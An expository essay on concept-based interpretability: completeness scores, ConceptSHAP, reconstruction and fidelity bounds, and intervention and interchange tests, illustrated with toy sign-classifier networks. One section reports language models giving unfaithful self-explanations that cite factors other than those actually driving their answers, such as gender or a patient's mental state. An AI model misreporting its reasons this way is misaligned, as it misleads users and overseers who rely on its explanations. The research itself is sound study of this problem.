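Kinney and Lombrozo consider four replies Woodward could make. He could explain why people's practice is a bad guide in this case, say that people are trading proportionality for another virtue such as simplicity, deny that they accept losses of information at all, or change his account to permit such losses. Kinney and Lombrozo favour the last. The acceptable loss would then depend on how much a person would pay for the missing information. Someone deciding whether to smoke, for example, might pay nothing extra to learn the brand.

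Woodward replied in the comments that he had been thinking of different cases, where compression is "pretty much without loss". For example, the temperature and pressure of a thin gas preserve virtually everything about its molecules that matters to its other large-scale properties, and physics explains why. He accepts that people also make real trade-offs, between different aims of causal reasoning or because information takes resources to acquire, remember and communicate. But he doubts that there is one correct way to make these trade-offs, and he thinks that merely giving each person a utility function explains little.

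Kinney and Watson had already built such a utility function into causal feature learning. In their example, the probability of dying before fifty is 0.026 for Marlboro smokers and 0.024 for smokers of other brands. Exact grouping therefore keeps the brands apart. It also, oddly, groups deaths before fifty with deaths after ninety, because the two are equally probable for every smoking habit in the example. Their alternative groups options together if all of them are best for the person concerned, or if none of them is. Both kinds of smoking are worse than not smoking, so they form one group. It groups effects together only if the person values them equally, which separates the early deaths from the late ones.

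They tried both methods on 13,140 weeks of wind speeds and sea temperatures from the Pacific. The original method found four wind patterns, including those that lead to El Niño and La Niña. The new method, given a preference for temperatures near 26°C, found only an extreme form of the pattern that leads to El Niño.

One might object that this method reveals the user's interests and nothing about the weather. Kinney and Watson reply that scientific discovery always serves some goal. I think the objection is partly right, because their rule is too crude. It groups all the inferior options together however much they differ, so a habit that killed everyone at thirty would be grouped with smoking. Someone who might fail to choose the best option would want to know how much worse one is than the other.

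Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, later tested how people make these choices. They measure loss as the mutual causal information of the finer variable minus that of the coarser one. For the choice between STOP and GO, replacing the exact hue with "red or not" loses nothing, and replacing it with "scarlet or not" loses 0.69 bits. Across six studies with 2,364 participants, people preferred coarser causal claims when nothing was lost, and also accepted losses, mainly when the missing information was irrelevant to their decision.

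These studies concern general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Kinney and Lombrozo mention earlier work by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people explaining particular events preferred concrete detail, even when it didn't help to predict the effect. Explaining why a network gave one particular output is more like explaining a particular event, so the new results may not apply to it. People may also prefer explanations that don't serve them well.

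Some of the disagreement disappears if we state more carefully what we are explaining. A person who doesn't care about the difference between 0.026 and 0.024 is asking a coarser question, and an explanation that ignores the difference can answer it completely.

But this doesn't help when a concept has real exceptions. Suppose one red sign in a hundred is maroon, and the toy network outputs GO for maroon. "Red" no longer has a determinate effect, although its specificity is still about 0.96. We can't remove the exception by asking a coarser question, since STOP and GO are already as coarse as the output gets. Whether to accept "it stopped because the sign was red" depends on how much harm a missed maroon sign would do, which an average in bits doesn't measure. Kinney and Lombrozo are right that we have to consider the value of the lost information here. If the network were driving a car, I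 would want the explanation to mention maroon.

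## What does a completeness score show?

Specificity is easy to calculate for a network with four possible inputs, because we can list the network's output for each one. For a photograph classifier with fifty graded concepts, almost every photograph has its own combination of concept values, so there are no groups to count. Researchers instead train a small model to predict the right answer from the concept values and measure how often it succeeds. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed a widely used measure of this kind, the completeness score, in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*.

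In their setting, a concept is a direction among the activations, and its value for an input measures how far the activations point that way. A decoder takes the concept values and produces a full set of activations, and the rest of the network turns these into a class as usual. The score is

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance).

- A_concepts is the accuracy that the best possible decoder achieves from the concept values.
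- A_network is the accuracy of the unaltered network.
- A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing.

Subtracting chance gives a useless vocabulary a score of 0, and the division gives a vocabulary that does as well as the network a score of 1. Nobody can try every decoder, so Yeh and colleagues trained a neural network with 500 hidden units as the decoder.

Suppose STOP is the correct label for the two reds and GO for the other colours. The toy network then has an accuracy of 1, and chance is 0.5. Given {red or not}, a decoder can produce a signal of 0.8 for red and 0.15 otherwise, and the prediction head gets all four colours right, so the score is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1. The exact hue also scores 1. Given {scarlet or not}, the best decoder gets every colour right except crimson, so the score is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

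### Concepts that work only together

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need for such a score with a network that computes XOR. Each input feature is independently on half the time, and the output depends on whether the number of "on" features is odd. The full list of features has a completeness of 1, but leaving out any one feature lowers the score to 0. The missing feature is as likely to be on as off, and switching it reverses the output, so someone who knew nineteen of twenty features could only guess the output.

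The altered toy network from earlier gives STOP for scarlet and green and GO for crimson and cyan, so it outputs STOP exactly when the concepts "red" and "scarlet or cyan" are both present or both absent. Each concept has a completeness score of 0 alone, but together they score 1. A researcher who tested concepts one at a time and kept only the promising ones would discard both. TCAV might miss them too, because it counts how often a small step in a concept's direction would raise the network's score for a class, and here the effect of one concept depends on the other.

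Completeness therefore belongs to a whole vocabulary. To divide it among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among people who worked together. Imagine adding concepts to an empty vocabulary one at a time. Each one raises completeness by an amount that depends on which concepts are already there. The ConceptSHAP value of a concept is its average gain over all possible orders:

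s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {c_i}) − η(S)],

where η is completeness, m is the number of concepts, and S runs over every set of concepts that excludes c_i. For the original toy network and the vocabulary {red, scarlet}, there are two orders:

| Order | Gain from red | Gain from scarlet |
|---|---|---|
| red, then scarlet | 1 | 0 |
| scarlet, then red | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

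The shares add up to the vocabulary's score, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, and a concept that never adds anything gets 0. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these properties and also combines shares consistently when we combine two scores. But a positive share doesn't show that the explanation needs the concept. "Scarlet" gets 0.25 here even though it adds nothing once we know whether the colour is red.

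### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also built a method that searches for concepts with high completeness. Completeness alone wouldn't make the concepts recognisable, so the method favours concepts that differ from one another and that each lie close to a group of similar image patches or phrases.

They first tried it on artificial images, where they knew the right answer. Each image could contain any of fifteen shapes in random colours. The network had to answer fifteen yes-or-no questions that depended only on the first five shapes, such as whether exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. Five discovery methods each proposed five concepts. Twenty graduate students then looked at the ten image patches closest to each concept and picked the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so each method had eight judges.

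With the completeness-based method, every student picked out all five relevant shapes. The averages for the other methods ranged from 2.75 to 3.9. The students who judged ACE, a method that clusters pieces of images, mostly agreed on what its five concepts were, but only three of these were relevant shapes. People can therefore easily recognise the concepts in a set even when the set leaves out much of what the answers depend on.

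The second experiment used photographs of 50 kinds of animals and a classifier with 90% accuracy. Yeh and colleagues searched for 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. Their method had higher completeness than every method they compared it with. One concept, an oval head with large black eyes, was important for classifying rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Another, grass, was important for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

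For film reviews, four concepts were enough for a completeness of 0.97. The network classified reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, so the concepts alone must have given about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 89%. Yeh and colleagues then added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. Before this change, the average prediction was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

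| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction with phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

All four concepts moved the prediction in the expected direction. The blunt insults of concept 1 moved it furthest, although concept 2 has the largest ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 doesn't cover. A concept's ConceptSHAP value, which is its share of the completeness score, is therefore a poor guide to how far the prediction moves when someone adds the concept's typical phrases. The published values add up to 0.90, although by definition they should add up to 0.97.

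### Rebuilding the activations

Many discovery methods don't aim at completeness directly. They look for concepts from which one can rebuild the activations. Kůr and colleagues show how the two aims are related. They describe such a method as an encoder, which turns activations into concept values, and a decoder, which turns the values back into activations. They then define three errors, each of them a root-mean-square difference over the inputs:

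- *Reconstruction error* compares the rebuilt activations with the original ones.
- *Fidelity error* compares the output that the prediction head computes from the rebuilt activations with the network's original output.
- *Model completeness error* compares the original output with the best prediction of it that any function could make from the concept values.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

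where L is the most by which the prediction head can magnify a difference between two sets of activations. The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and applying the head is one way of predicting the output, so the best way can't be worse. The second follows from the definition of L.

We can check this on the toy network's confidence score, which is the signal, so L = 1. We use the vocabulary {red or not} and a rather poor decoder. The decoder produces a signal of 0.9 and a spare of 0.8 for red, and 0.2 for both otherwise.

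| Colour | True signal, spare | Rebuilt signal, spare | Signal error | Spare error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 0.9, 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| crimson | 0.7, 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cyan | 0.2, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| green | 0.1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The reconstruction error includes the errors in both columns and comes to √(0.21 / 4) = 0.229. The fidelity error includes only the signal's errors, because the score doesn't depend on the spare, and comes to √(0.05 / 4) = 0.112. The best prediction of the score is 0.8 for red and 0.15 otherwise, which gives a completeness error of √(0.025 / 4) = 0.079. So 0.079 ≤ 0.112 ≤ 0.229, as the theorem requires.

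Kůr and colleagues measured the same gaps in ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five discovery methods. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of the bound one stage earlier. It was below the bound partly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the head's output. When they trained other functions to predict the outputs from the concept values, the fidelity error fell by at most about 9%.

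If L isn't large, a small reconstruction error therefore guarantees that the vocabulary is nearly complete, but a large error doesn't show that it is incomplete. For example, the shade can't be recovered from "red or not", but that concept is still complete for the choice between STOP and GO.

The guarantee covers the scores but not the chosen class. Signals of 0.499 and 0.501 are almost identical, but one gives GO and the other STOP, so no finite L exists for the choice of class. Yeh and colleagues make a related point about principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions that best rebuild the activations. These directions also maximise an approximation of completeness only under very strict conditions, because later layers can turn a tiny difference in activations into a different answer.

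### Contributions that add up

People also call an explanation complete when the contributions it assigns to the concepts add up to the output. This can be true without the vocabulary containing everything needed to predict the output, and vice versa.

The altered toy network shows how the sum can be wrong. Its output is 1 for STOP and 0 for GO. When the input is scarlet, "red" and "scarlet or cyan" are both present, and the output is 1. When both concepts are absent, the colour is green and the output is also 1, so the baseline is 1. Occlusion measures contributions by removing one concept at a time from the full set. Removing "red" gives cyan, and removing "scarlet or cyan" gives crimson. The output is 0 in both cases, so each concept contributes 1, and the total with the baseline is 3. Insertion adds one concept at a time to the baseline. Adding either concept lowers the output from 1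 to 0, so each contributes −1, and the total with the baseline is −1. Neither total matches the true output of 1, even though the vocabulary is perfectly complete.

In the worked example with the poor decoder, the sum of the baseline and the contributions does not equal the network's score. For crimson, the baseline is 0.2 and "red" contributes 0.7, for a total of 0.9, but the network's actual score is 0.7.

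Kůr and colleagues split the error of an attribution into two parts. Additivity error is the difference between the sum of the contributions and the output computed from the rebuilt activations. Fidelity error is the difference between that output and the real one. The total error is at most the sum of the two. If the decoder and the head together only compute a weighted sum plus a constant, additivity error is zero, and occlusion and insertion give the same contributions. This is common because many discovery methods have linear decoders, and the final layer of a classifier is usually linear before it converts scores to probabilities. In the ResNet-50 tests, the four methods with linear decoders had additivity errors below 0.00002 but fidelity errors of about 6. A low additivity error is therefore no evidence that the contributions add up to the network's real output.

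### Labels and data

The completeness score compares the decoder's answers with the true labels rather than with the network's own outputs, which can reverse the ranking of two concepts. Suppose the black-or-white animal classifier is meant to tell cats from dogs, but outputs "cat" for every white animal and "dog" for every black one, and is right 90% of the time. Given the concept "cat", a decoder can produce a white animal's activations for every cat and a black animal's for every dog, so its answers are always correct. "Cat" therefore scores higher than "white", even though "white" is the concept that determines the network's outputs.

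| Concept | Completeness against true labels | Completeness against the network's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.25 | (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 |
| white | (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1 | (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1 |

The concept that the network doesn't use gets the higher score against the labels, and the score even exceeds 1.

A defender of completeness can simply replace the labels with the outputs. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, do exactly that, on the grounds that whether people repaid their loans is irrelevant to how their professions influenced a model's loan decisions. They also prove that a yes-or-no concept and a two-way output require no trained decoder. If we write the outputs as +1 and −1, the best accuracy is

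½ + ½ Σ |average output when the concept has value v| × P(v),

where the sum covers both values. For "scarlet or not", the average output is 1 a quarter of the time and −⅓ three-quarters of the time, so the best accuracy is ½ + ½ (¼ + ¼) = 0.75, as before. *FACE* (2025) builds the comparison with the network's outputs into the search for concepts, by penalising any difference between the predictions from the original and the rebuilt activations.

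An explanation may match the network's top class and still get the class scores wrong. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) tested concepts from ICE on a classifier with 101 kinds of objects. A weighted sum of the concepts gave the same top class as the network for 98.9% of images, but on average it assigned about 63% of the probability to the wrong classes. This matters if we are explaining the scores and not just the chosen class.

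Like specificity, completeness depends on the test data. If nine in ten reds are scarlet, completeness for "scarlet or not" rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance term should also depend on the data, and should be the accuracy of the best constant guess. Suppose only one sign in ten is red. A decoder that always leads to GO is right 90% of the time, so if we set chance at 50%, a vocabulary with no concepts scores 0.8.

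A defender of the score can reply that we should explain a network on the kind of data it will meet. Yeh and colleagues also define a separate score for each class, which keeps common classes from outweighing rare ones. But that wouldn't help with crimson, because crimson and scarlet belong to the same class.

### How much work the decoder does

The definition of completeness uses the best of all decoders, so a meaningless direction can be as complete as "red". One example in the toy network is the signal minus three-quarters of the spare. In ascending order, its values are −0.05 for crimson, 0.1 for green, 0.15 for scarlet and 0.2 for cyan, so the STOP and GO colours alternate. A linear decoder can only divide the values at one point, so it gets at most three colours right, for a completeness of 0.5. A flexible decoder can treat each value separately and reach 1.

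In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that even a random direction carries predictive information. The values of a named concept can also carry more information than its name suggests, a problem called leakage. Passing the decoder's activations through the network's own head gives little protection, because the decoder can compute the answer itself and then output whatever activations make the head produce it.

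Kumar and Ahuja tested this on the same object classifier, using two explanations. The "perfect" one used the final layer's own weights as concepts, and the random one used random directions with random importances. A decoder of the kind that Yeh and colleagues trained matched the network's top class for 9% of images with the perfect concepts and 97.6% with the random ones. A simple weighted sum matched it for 100% of images with the perfect concepts and 1.3% with the random ones.

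Decoder power can't be the whole explanation for these numbers, because the best possible decoder would have done very well with the perfect concepts. The training must have failed to find that decoder. Kumar and Ahuja also gave the decoder a single concept value for each class in turn, whereas Yeh and colleagues' decoder receives all the values together. The experiment shows that a trained decoder can be a very bad estimate of the best one, and that a high score means little until someone compares it with the score of random concepts.

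Kumar and Ahuja propose using the weighted sum as the decoder, because readers of the explanation have to work out the output from the concepts mentally, and a complicated decoder hides how hard that is. But their version applies only to the final layer. A weighted sum with one cut-off also gets at most three of the four colours right for the altered toy network, even when it uses the complete pair of concepts.

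Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, ask separately whether a prediction comes only from units that people can interpret, and whether people can follow the calculation from those units to the prediction. A neural network applied to readable concepts meets the first condition but not the second. A defender of completeness scores can say that they were only meant to establish whether information is missing, and that a powerful decoder is the right choice for that purpose.

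A reader can also do the decoding. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave explanations of text classifiers to language models, as stand-ins for people, and had them predict the classifiers' outputs on new texts. Concepts from PCA, which packs as much information as possible into a few directions, ranked below no explanation. Across all the methods, however, measures of how much information the concepts preserve correlated positively with how well the language models predicted the outputs. Preserving information seems to help a reader, but only if the information is in a form the reader can use. We don't yet know whether the methods would rank in the same order with human readers.

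### Needless detail

Completeness measures only prediction, so unlike proportionality it gives the exact hue as high a score as "red or not".

The usual reply is to look for the smallest vocabulary that keeps the score high. *ReCBM* (2026) ranks concepts by how much they matter to the task and how hard they are to reconstruct from the others, then searches for a small set that loses no accuracy. Kumar and Ahuja plot their measure against the number of concepts. For two of the seven methods they tested, the results improved steadily and then levelled off, which suggests where to stop adding concepts. Several others barely improved or got worse, so their plots suggest no stopping point.

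Removing concepts works only if the vocabulary already contains the right ones. If we start from the exact hue, we can drop "cyan" and "green" and keep a score of 1 with "scarlet" and "crimson". Dropping "scarlet" or "crimson" too lowers the score to 0.5. Removal can't produce "red", because that would require merging those two concepts.

### Predicting without changing anything

Calculating a concept's completeness doesn't require intervening on it, so the score has the same weakness as a probe's accuracy. In the toy network, a concept consisting only of the spare has a completeness of 1, even though the head doesn't use the spare. If the vocabulary contains both the spare and "signal above 0.5", ConceptSHAP gives each half the credit. Similarly, grass in the animal photographs could have a high share of the completeness even if the classifier detects it without using it to make the decision.

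Maximizing completeness can even make this worse. Yeh and colleagues note in their review that once researchers remove concepts' accidental correlations with the label, the concepts will never be fully complete, because those correlations help predict the label.

Defenders of completeness scores argue that they avoid the problems of changing a network's activations. Kumar and Ahuja describe these problems in detail. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, and may disturb other concepts. It can also create activations that no real input would produce, and the network's response to those may mean very little. This warning about careless interventions is fair, but a trained decoder used to measure completeness can also produce equally unnatural activations as input to the network's head.

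A low score is more conclusive than a high one, at least when we measure it against the network's outputs with a good decoder. If even the best decoder can't recover the outputs from the concept values, the outputs depend on something the vocabulary leaves out. We don't need an intervention to establish this.

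## How can one test whether the network uses the concepts?

A concept can predict a network's output without affecting it, so testing whether the network uses the concept requires changing something and watching the output. A new version of the toy network makes it easier to compare ways of doing this. The network receives whole signs, and in the data every red sign is octagonal and every other sign is round. Its inner layer computes two numbers, called units, one that registers red and one that registers octagons. The prediction head outputs STOP whenever the red unit is above 0.5 and does not use the octagon unit.

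| Sign | Red unit | Octagon unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet octagon | 1 | 1 | STOP |
| crimson octagon | 1 | 1 | STOP |
| cyan circle | 0 | 0 | GO |
| green circle | 0 | 0 | GO |

Anyone who knows whether a sign is an octagon can predict the output every time, so "octagon" has a completeness score of 1, the same as "red". But overwriting the octagon unit never changes the output.

A researcher could test whether the network uses the concepts by changing the sign, by adding or removing a concept in the activations, or by swapping activations between two signs. Each test can show more about the inside of the network than the one before it, but also rests on more assumptions.

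### Changing the concept in the input

The simplest test is to repaint or reshape a sign and run the network again. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where I is the image and E is the average over images. Let STOP count as 1 and GO as 0. If we make every sign octagonal and leave the colours alone, half of the signs are still red, so the average output is 0.5. If we make every sign round, the average is again 0.5. The effect of "octagon" is therefore 0, while the effect of "red" is 1 − 0 = 1. Comparing the octagons already in the data with the circles would have given a difference of 1 for both concepts.

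Goyal and colleagues found the same thing in a trained network that classified images of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough data the network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar had no effect on the network's answer. TCAV nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0. When each class had equal numbers of red and green bars, TCAV correctly gave colour a score of 0, so the correlation in the data probably caused the error.

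But an average effect of 0 doesn't always mean that the network doesn't use the concept. The altered toy network from earlier outputs STOP for scarlet and green and GO for crimson and cyan. Suppose we remove "red" while keeping "scarlet or cyan" unchanged. Scarlet becomes cyan, which lowers the output from 1 (STOP) to 0 (GO), and crimson becomes green, which raises it from 0 to 1. The average effect is 0 even though both outputs changed. It is safer to check the effects on individual inputs as well.

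Editing the concepts in a text is harder than recolouring a bar. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to do it, starting from 2,299 real restaurant reviews. The workers changed what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and tried to leave everything else alone. In one illustration, "excellent lobster" becomes "terrible lobster" while the complaint about a rude waiter stays the same. This produced 15,089 texts in total, and five other people gave each one a star rating. Abraham and colleagues then trained a language model, BERT, to predict the ratings and measured how much each edit changed its predictions.

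| Change from negative to positive | Effect on the classifier's rating | Effect on people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| food | 1.90 stars | 1.84 stars |
| service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The classifier ranks the four concepts in the same order as people do, but service changes its ratings by 1.42 stars, compared with 0.98 for people. An explanation of the classifier should report 1.42, even though 0.98 is closer to what diners think.

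Abraham and colleagues used these measured effects to check six methods that estimate a concept's effect without seeing the edited review. They compared the methods with a crude baseline, which finds another review that seems to have the desired concept values and takes the difference between the network's predictions for the two reviews. Only two of the six methods matched the baseline on any of the three error measures. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did not, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because, unlike the baseline, they lacked information about whether an edit made a concept positive or negative.

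Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that a crowdworker's edit only approximates the text that would have existed if the concept had been different. They instead write down a causal model of how the concepts influence one another and have GPT-4o write a text from the concept values. To edit a text, they change one value, update the concepts that depend on it, and generate the text again with the same imaginary author and outline. The best method they tested had an average error of about 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and put effects in the right order about 74% of the time. Asking a language model to edit the text did much worse, at 0.55 and 49%, although earlier researchers had found it the best method on the restaurant reviews.

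If we let a change in one concept also change the concepts that depend on it, the test no longer measures only the network's use of the first concept. In the job applications, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience. Suppose that sign makers choose a sign's shape first and then paint every octagon red. Changing a circle to an octagon would then also change its colour, and the output would go from GO to STOP. "Octagon" would have an effect of 1 even on a network that ignores shape. That effect correctly describes the sign makers and the network together, but to find out whether the network itself uses shape, we have to hold the colour fixed.

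### Checking what models say about themselves

Language models can also explain their own answers, often by citing concepts, and researchers can check these explanations by editing the input. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5 choosing between a man and a woman for a nursing job. The model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the candidate who was now a woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

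To measure this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between how far each concept shifted the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cited it.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
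| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions, and the uncertainty is large (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on social bias), so the ranking of the models may not be reliable. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

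Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, by asking whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model to predict its answer to a similar question. Their measure has the same form as the completeness score:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

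The gain was between 11% and 37%. But for 5–15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. But it chose to swerve when the experimenters swapped the men and the women.

Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that change one concept at a time for missing concepts that matter only in combination. They take similar questions from real data and let them differ in up to two features. This avoids unrealistic edits, but it brings back the problem with octagons. If the data contain no round red signs, "because it is an octagon" helps a predictor as much as "because it is red". The gain measures prediction, so it can't replace an edit that separates the two concepts.

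An explanation that sounds convincing still has to be tested against the network's behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models could edit an input so that their own answer would change. Larger models succeeded more often. When prompts guided the models with rationales, the edits were smaller and agreed better with human judgement, but they changed the models' answers less often.

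### Removing and adding concepts in the activations

Editing the input shows that the output depends on a concept but not how the network carries it from one to the other. To study that, researchers intervene on the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing a property from the activations and observing whether the network's behaviour changes. In the simplest version, a researcher trains a probe for the concept and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

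h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w,

where h is the list of activations and w is the direction. As Barez and colleagues point out, this assumes that the probe can read the concept and that the erasure removes nothing else.

The second assumption fails for the octagons. The two units have the same value for every sign in the data, so common fitting methods give them equal weight in a probe trained to detect octagons, and the direction is w = (1, 1). A red octagon has activations (1, 1), and the formula gives (1, 1) − (2 / 2)(1, 1) = (0, 0). The red unit is now 0, so the output changes to GO. The researcher tried to erase "octagon" but also erased "red", and the result looks like evidence that the network uses shape. With enough round red signs in the training data, the probe could have learned the direction (0, 1). Erasing that direction leaves (1, 0), and the output stays at STOP.

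Adding a concept, often called steering, can go wrong in the same way. A common method is to take the average activations for inputs with the concept, subtract the average for inputs without it, and add the difference to a new input's activations. For octagons and circles, the difference is (1, 1). Adding it to the activations for a green circle turns on the red unit, and the network outputs STOP. Successful steering shows that something in the added direction drives the output, but it may not be the concept the direction is named after.

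Toker and colleagues also tested erasure, using a refined linear method called LEACE on texts in which patients describe their symptoms. LEACE had an error of 0.65 and ordered effects correctly only 46% of the time, compared with 0.36 and 75% for the best method on the same texts. The only method that did worse was asking a language model to edit the texts. LEACE may have done poorly partly because the symptoms are correlated, since the disease determines all of them in the study's causal model.

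An edit can also mislead by putting the network into a state it never enters by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small example in which three inner units feed into a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural members of class A activate the first unit or the second, but never the third. Grant and colleagues take a member of class B and add the average difference between the classes. The score rises to 0.5 and the network outputs class A. This apparent success comes entirely from the third unit, since the first two are both at 0, so the edit has changed the output through a pathway that the network doesn't use for any natural input.

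Grant and colleagues also tested three common ways of editing or rebuilding the activations of real networks. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other. This is harmless if the difference lies in directions that the rest of the network ignores, as with any change to the octagon unit. It can also cause harm that is easy to miss, because an edit may not affect the output in one context but change it in another. They recommend reporting how unnatural the edited activations are and repeating the test in several contexts. They also trained interventions to stay close to natural activations. On artificial data, this reduced the average divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without making the interventions less successful, though they warn that a small divergence may still activate a hidden pathway.

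The octagon case shows that tests can't always avoid unnatural combinations of concepts. In the data, the red unit is never 1 when the octagon unit is 0, so any test that separates the two concepts has to create a new combination, either by editing a unit or by showing the network a round red sign. We know this is safe in the toy network because we know what the head does. We usually don't know that for a real network, which is another reason to compare several edits.

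### Swapping activations between two inputs

A researcher can copy activations from another input, as Huang and Chang did with their images of black shapes, instead of inventing new values. This is called an interchange intervention. Each part of the edited state is then natural, although the combination may not be. The researcher can also predict the effect of each swap and compare it with the result.

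The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to this subtotal. Given 1, 3 and 5, the subtotal is 4 and the answer is 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, the subtotal is 9. If we put the second subtotal into the first calculation, the answer should be 9 + 5 = 14. We then run the network on 1, 3 and 5, but replace the activations that we think carry the subtotal with those from its run on 4, 5 and 6. If the network outputs 14, the hypothesis has passed one test.

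The hypothesis here is a small causal model with its own variables and rules. It is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two always lead to matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the high-level model and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω finds the corresponding intervention on the high-level model, and τ translates the network's state into the high-level model's terms. So we can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the simple model, and we should get the same answer both ways.

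Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. For the signs, one hypothesis is that the network outputs STOP when the sign is red and that the red unit carries this information. A rival hypothesis is that the network outputs STOP when the sign is an octagon and that the octagon unit carries this information. Under either hypothesis, replacing the unit's value with its value for another sign should produce the output that belongs to that other sign.

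| Sign shown | Value copied from | Predicted output | Output after swapping the red unit | Output after swapping the octagon unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red octagon | red octagon | STOP | STOP | STOP |
| red octagon | green circle | GO | GO | STOP |
| green circle | red octagon | STOP | STOP | GO |
| green circle | green circle | GO | GO | GO |

The red hypothesis is right in all four cases, so its IIA is 1.0. The octagon hypothesis is right in two, so its IIA is 0.5, although it predicts the network's ordinary outputs perfectly.

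The octagon unit scores 0.5 even though it has no effect on the network's output, because the hypothesis is right only when both signs have the same output anyway. If nine in ten pairs were of that kind, the unit would score 0.9. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know the score from swapping nothing.

A high IIA doesn't show that the concept has the right name, either. Suppose somebody tests the octagon hypothesis again but assumes that the *red* unit carries the information about shape. The predictions and the network's behaviour are the same as before for every pair of signs in the data, so the octagon hypothesis now has an IIA of 1.0. The swaps correctly identify the unit that matters but don't establish whether it registers colour or shape. To settle that, we have to show the network a round red sign. An explanation in concepts therefore needs both swaps inside the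 network and edits to its input.

In real networks, one variable is often spread over many units that each carry other information too. Distributed alignment search therefore first rotates the activations, which describes the same state along new axes. It trains the rotation so that swapping values along a few of these axes has the effects that the high-level model predicts. Because this training optimizes IIA directly, researchers need to measure the final score on new inputs.

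### A circuit in a language model

Researchers have also used interventions to test explanations of how a language model completes a sentence. The best-known case concerns GPT-2 and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified a circuit, a small part of the network that they believed does this task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the original test and examines how much the result depends on the test's details.

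The test leaves the circuit alone and removes the information about the task from everything else. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 on similar sentences with three different names, so that no name appeared twice. They averaged each part's activations over these sentences and put the averages in place of the real activations outside the circuit. Then they measured how strongly the network still preferred the right name:

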